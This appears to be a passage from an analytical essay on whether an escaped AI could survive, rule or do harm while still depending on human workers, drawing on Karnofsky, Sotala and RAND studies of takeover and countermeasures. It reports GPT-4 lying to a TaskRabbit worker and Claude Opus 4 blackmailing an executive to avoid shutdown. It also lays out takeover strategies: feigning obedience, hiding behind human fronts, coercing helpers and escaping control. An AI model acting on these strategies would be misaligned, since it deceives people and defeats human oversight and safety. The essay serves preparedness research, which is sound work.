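Binder argues that physics limits even nanotechnology, which would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. Only machines that did everything locally might double in days.

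An escaped AI could hardly build such an industry in secret. By Binder's figures, a square metre of film yields about 40 watts on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 25 square kilometres of it. The AI would do better to let companies build the robots and power plants for profit and take control of them later. In Binder's model of an open boom with heavy investment, robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, although total output takes several years to double.

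### From tens of millions of people to thousands

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted them. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, and work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

Cotra then asked Lee about a weaker milestone, a population of AIs that a thousand unskilled people could sustain. The people would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything, if people put up with it, which he hopes they wouldn't. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the awkward jobs left over. Lee still didn't believe thousands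 of people would be enough.

His reason is that the work is spread over many places. Somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a fibre-optic cable. If 20,000 mines, factories and stretches of network each needed one person on call at all hours, and each person was on call for 40 hours a week, it would take 84,000 people, even if each of them worked for only ten minutes a day.

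The arithmetic of automation also supports Lee's view. If sustaining today's AIs takes 30 million people and robots take over 99% of the work, 300,000 people are still needed. Reducing that to 3,000 would require automating 99.99%, and Lee expects the last few per cent to be the hardest to automate. Cotra could answer that an AI wouldn't have to keep the present economy going. It could drop most products, gather its industry in a few places and stockpile spare parts. That would cut the number of sites, but the AI would have to rebuild much of the supply chain before it could do without the old one.

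Binder interprets the same leftover jobs differently. He argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, output could grow twenty-fold before labour ran short, because displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. That holds for workers who are willing to move. But if the one task is essential and the people doing it walk out, all output stops, not just a twentieth of it.

### Whether the helpers must know whom they serve

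Hardly any of the tens of millions of people who sustain today's AIs think they work for one, and an escaped AI could benefit from their work in the same way. The number of people an AI needs is therefore a poor guide to how many must know about it. The number needed matters most after the AI is discovered, when it can keep only the people it can still fool, force or win over. Cotra thinks that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced people and willing defectors become a serious danger.

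Hiring strangers is the easiest method, and AIs have already done it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes a test in which the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. A researcher operated the site for the model. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. In February 2026 a site called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for errands directly.

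Workers may not mind knowing that their employer is an AI. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and the prices, and paid employees of a partner company, Andon Labs, by the hour to fill the shelves. These workers knew an AI was giving the orders. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts, so workers who know their employer is an AI could also take advantage of it.

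With stolen identities and one paid helper, an escaped AI could work remotely for hundreds of companies that thought they had hired a person. North Korean programmers have used the same method to get jobs at American companies. One of their helpers, Christina Chapman, kept the companies' laptops running at her home in Arizona so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme covered more than 300 companies and earned about $17 million in roughly three years. But it also left a trail of payments, addresses and laptops that led investigators to Chapman, and a court sent her to prison in 2025.

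Coercion is harder to extend to many people. In a simulation that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 controlled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, although Anthropic had designed the situation to leave it few other options. A threat like that may work on one person with a secret, but forcing thousands to work takes guards and locked buildings. The scam compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia have both, and the UN estimated in 2023 that criminals were holding more than 200,000 people there. An AI without robots would have to hire human guards and give them a reason to stay loyal.

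An escaped AI would not need to guard people who helped it willingly. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal after talking to it publicly on Twitter. He knew it was an AI, and its creator was still supervising it. A small gift from a rich man is very different from helping an AI against humanity, but it shows that some people will give an AI resources just because they find it interesting.

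Allies who know the truth can also change their minds. If each has a 1% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that none of them does so that year is about 82% for twenty allies and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. An AI that needed secrecy could therefore tell only a few of its helpers the truth. An AI that no longer needed secrecy could recruit openly, and its followers wouldn't need any skills if it instructed them through earpieces. They would still have to live near the right mines and factories, or be willing to move there.

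## What an escaped AI could do while it still needed people

An AI that relied on millions of workers couldn't kill everyone and keep operating. It might still be able to do enormous harm or rule the people it relied on.

| What the AI achieves | Human help it needs | How long it needs the help |
|---|---|---|
| Great damage | Perhaps a few people, who may not know what they are doing | Until it has done the damage |
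| Lasting power over people | Large numbers who obey, willingly or not | As long as it rules, unless machines replace them |
| Survival without people | A great deal while people build its machines, then none | Until the machines can maintain and copy themselves |

Dependence on people rules out only the last of these. Rulers have always depended on the people they rule. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service governed well over 200 million people in British India. They relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and railway workers, yet British rule lasted until 1947. Dependence does even less to prevent damage, because someone who relies on others for food and electricity can still do them terrible harm.

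### Enough power to do harm

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. He considers Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", the focus of most writing about escaped AIs, too high a standard. He proposes a "major strategic advantage" instead, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI could reach that level by being very good at one dangerous thing and mediocre at everything else. Even human-level intelligence can be enough, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

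One objection is that a sensible AI would not attack before it could win, since doing great damage while it still needed people would reveal it and might destroy its own power supply. Sotala answers that waiting is also risky if other AIs exist, because one of them might act first.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of succeeding now and would have a 30% chance in two years. If nothing threatens it in the meantime, it should wait. But if a rival has a 10% chance of defeating it each month, it has only about an 8% chance of lasting two years. Waiting would then give it about a 2.4% chance of success, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail.

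An AI might also act early for reasons other than conquest. Sotala suggests it may only want more freedom, or protection from stronger AIs. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that decides designing its own successor is too risky, because the successor might not share its goals. Since it can't safely become more capable, it may flee instead of waiting.

These are good reasons to expect some AIs to break away early, but weaker reasons to expect them to kill millions of people, since an AI trying to survive would usually do better to avoid attention. The danger is greater if the AI misjudges what will help it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

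### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He asks readers to suppose that AIs can do any job a person could do remotely by computer, and that for some reason they all want to overthrow humanity. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Of these, only killing everyone would require the AIs to be self-sufficient.

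His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes 10^30 calculations to train the AI and 10^14 per second to run one copy. The computing power that trained it could therefore run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough for about 317 million copies to work for a year, which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs, but even if each needed a hundred times as much, there would still be about three million copies, more than any private company employs.

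Karnofsky expects companies to spread these AIs through the economy because it is profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well until they had a chance to act together, since attacking too early would be hopeless. They would also need a "headquarters" where they could run servers that nobody could switch off. Human allies could buy the property and rent the machines in their own names. If people deliberately ran only a few AIs, the world would have plenty of spare chips, and a single escaped AI could use them to run copies of itself.

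The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AIs would all work together. If they had different goals, people could use some of them against the others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power is no help if AIs as a group want something different from people and are willing to coordinate. That is true, but he asked readers to assume both conditions at the start. The cooperation among OpenAI's agents is only weak evidence that AIs would coordinate, because those agents shared a problem.

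An AI's headquarters would also need electricity and spare parts from outside, so a government that recognised the headquarters could cut off its supplies. Karnofsky thinks that by then the AI, like some small countries, might have enough destructive power to make governments hesitate. North Korea, for example, depends on imported oil, but its weapons discourage other countries from invading. An AI that could do great damage might threaten to do so to keep its supplies coming.

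### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether an AI could go further and kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

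The team looked at whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. This is a very high standard, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule it out for disease. They concluded that deliberately heating the climate could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in doing so, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

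In every case the AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people

The last condition matters because some people would survive the first disaster in isolated places, and the AI would have to keep hunting them after society had collapsed. The Sociable quotes the researchers as saying that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to. He opposes halting AI development and recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic monitoring.

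The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, roughly one in 7,800 Dutch people, and the Netherlands surrendered. It argued that an AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A commenter replied that this changed the question, because RAND had chosen to study extinction.

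Both points are fair, but the Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already invaded when the bombs fell, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation that followed is more instructive because the Germans ran the country largely through Dutch officials, police and railway workers who stayed in their jobs.

### What would hold a dependent AI back

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep some of them alive. If 50 million people sustain today's AIs, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, they make up about 0.6% of the world's population. Those people also need farmers, doctors and teachers, but even if the true number were ten times as high, the AI would have no direct need for about 94% of humanity. Its need would still protect many more people than it directly relied on, because a disaster that killed billions could hardly spare every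 mine and chip factory. This protection would weaken as robots took over more jobs, and it would not guarantee good treatment, since slave owners needed their slaves and still mistreated them.

A bargain might protect people better. They could supply electricity and chips, and the AI could supply inventions or money. Karnofsky imagines AIs telling potential allies that they will probably end up in charge and will treat those who helped them better. But the AI would have no practical reason to keep such a promise once it could manage alone. People would have to keep something it couldn't replace, and *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* suggests kill switches as a source of leverage. If people gave the AI robots and chip factories in exchange for its help, they would make it less dependent on them, whereas computing time on machines they controlled would keep it dependent.

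Waiting may appeal to an AI most, because companies are already building robots and power plants, and it only has to behave well until they have built enough. That could restrain it for years, or for decades if Lee is right about robots. But a patient AI looks the same as an obedient one, so people might not know that they had limited time to act. They would also come to rely on it. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but its advice has always been right, so no employee will risk their job by ignoring it.

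The restraint that comes from needing people could also fail before the AI was self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which AIs and robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. An AI that wrongly decided they were replaceable might destroy both humanity and itself.

### Countermeasures after an escape

Vermeer then assessed three measures against an AI that had already spread around the world, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The United States might be able to take each of them quickly and by itself, with worldwide effect.

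| Measure | Purpose | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage electronics and power grids with electromagnetic pulses | Widespread blackouts, and perhaps nuclear war if another country takes them for an attack | Buildings partly shield computers, and nobody can predict the damage |
| An internet shutdown | Stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating | Disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | Data can take too many other routes, and the AI stays on the machines it has reached |
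| Other AI programs | Compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete it | The new programs might also get out of control | Nobody knows whether they could beat it while people kept control of them |

Vermeer doubts the nuclear option is viable. A single explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. People would also lose the power and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI.

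The internet has no single off switch. It has more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet, and companies have laid or planned over 600 undersea cables. The United States has the most influence over the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based there. But many computers keep their own copies of the directory, and an AI could use numerical addresses without looking them up.

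Vermeer thinks defensive AI programs are relatively more likely to work, though still speculative. Defenders could give their program whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. He concludes that existing tools may not be effective, so governments should plan together in advance and focus on preventing an escape.

This assessment is pessimistic, but it assumes an AI that can already survive without human maintainers. It also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter the AI or bargain with it. People would have better prospects against an AI that still needed them. If an internet shutdown separated its copies, each copy would still depend on local electricity and repairs. People could search one site at a time, although they would also have to cope with the shutdown.

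*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that tested how officials might respond. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players wanted to confront China if it was behind the attack but work closely with it if a rogue AI was, and they couldn't do both. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, so the players had to guess the agents' goals.

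Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They also said the country had no plan for such a crisis. They agreed on some steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

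In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps. Governments and companies had no shared framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommended that developers rehearse their responses and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

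Another approach is to protect the targets. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that defences that could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm would also work against an AI acting for a criminal or a hostile state. But the defenders would have to find the flaws in power grids and water systems before the AI did, just as people building a box to contain an AI would have to find the flaws in the box. Simple physical measures look more promising than clever software, because an AI can't reconnect a cable from a distance. Some players in the RAND exercises wanted shutdown switches built into the machines themselves.

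### Refusing to work for an unknown customer

In principle, people could defeat an AI that depends on them by refusing to supply it, but they would first have to identify its orders. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a day, 100 of them from the AI, and use a test that catches 99% of the AI's orders but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would flag 99 of the AI's orders and 9,999 legitimate ones. If suppliers refused every flagged order, they would turn away about a hundred legitimate orders for each one from the AI.

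People trying to stop an escaped AI could do better by concentrating on goods that the AI needs and few companies sell, such as advanced chips or very large amounts of rented computing power. A chipmaker with a few hundred big customers can send someone to inspect each one. The AI could still hide behind a real company with human directors, as North Korean programmers hid behind Americans who looked after their laptops. But it would need a convincing company for every large purchase, and the people running each one might expose it.

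A strike can hurt people more than its target, even when they know whom they are refusing to work for. In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to hamper the German army, and about 30,000 workers walked out. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The strike and the blockade helped cause a famine that winter, which killed about 20,000 people. An AI with enough robots to keep its own power stations running could withstand a strike in the same way. Refusing to work for an escaped AI would be most effective early, before it could replace human workers, but people would also be least likely to know then that it had escaped.
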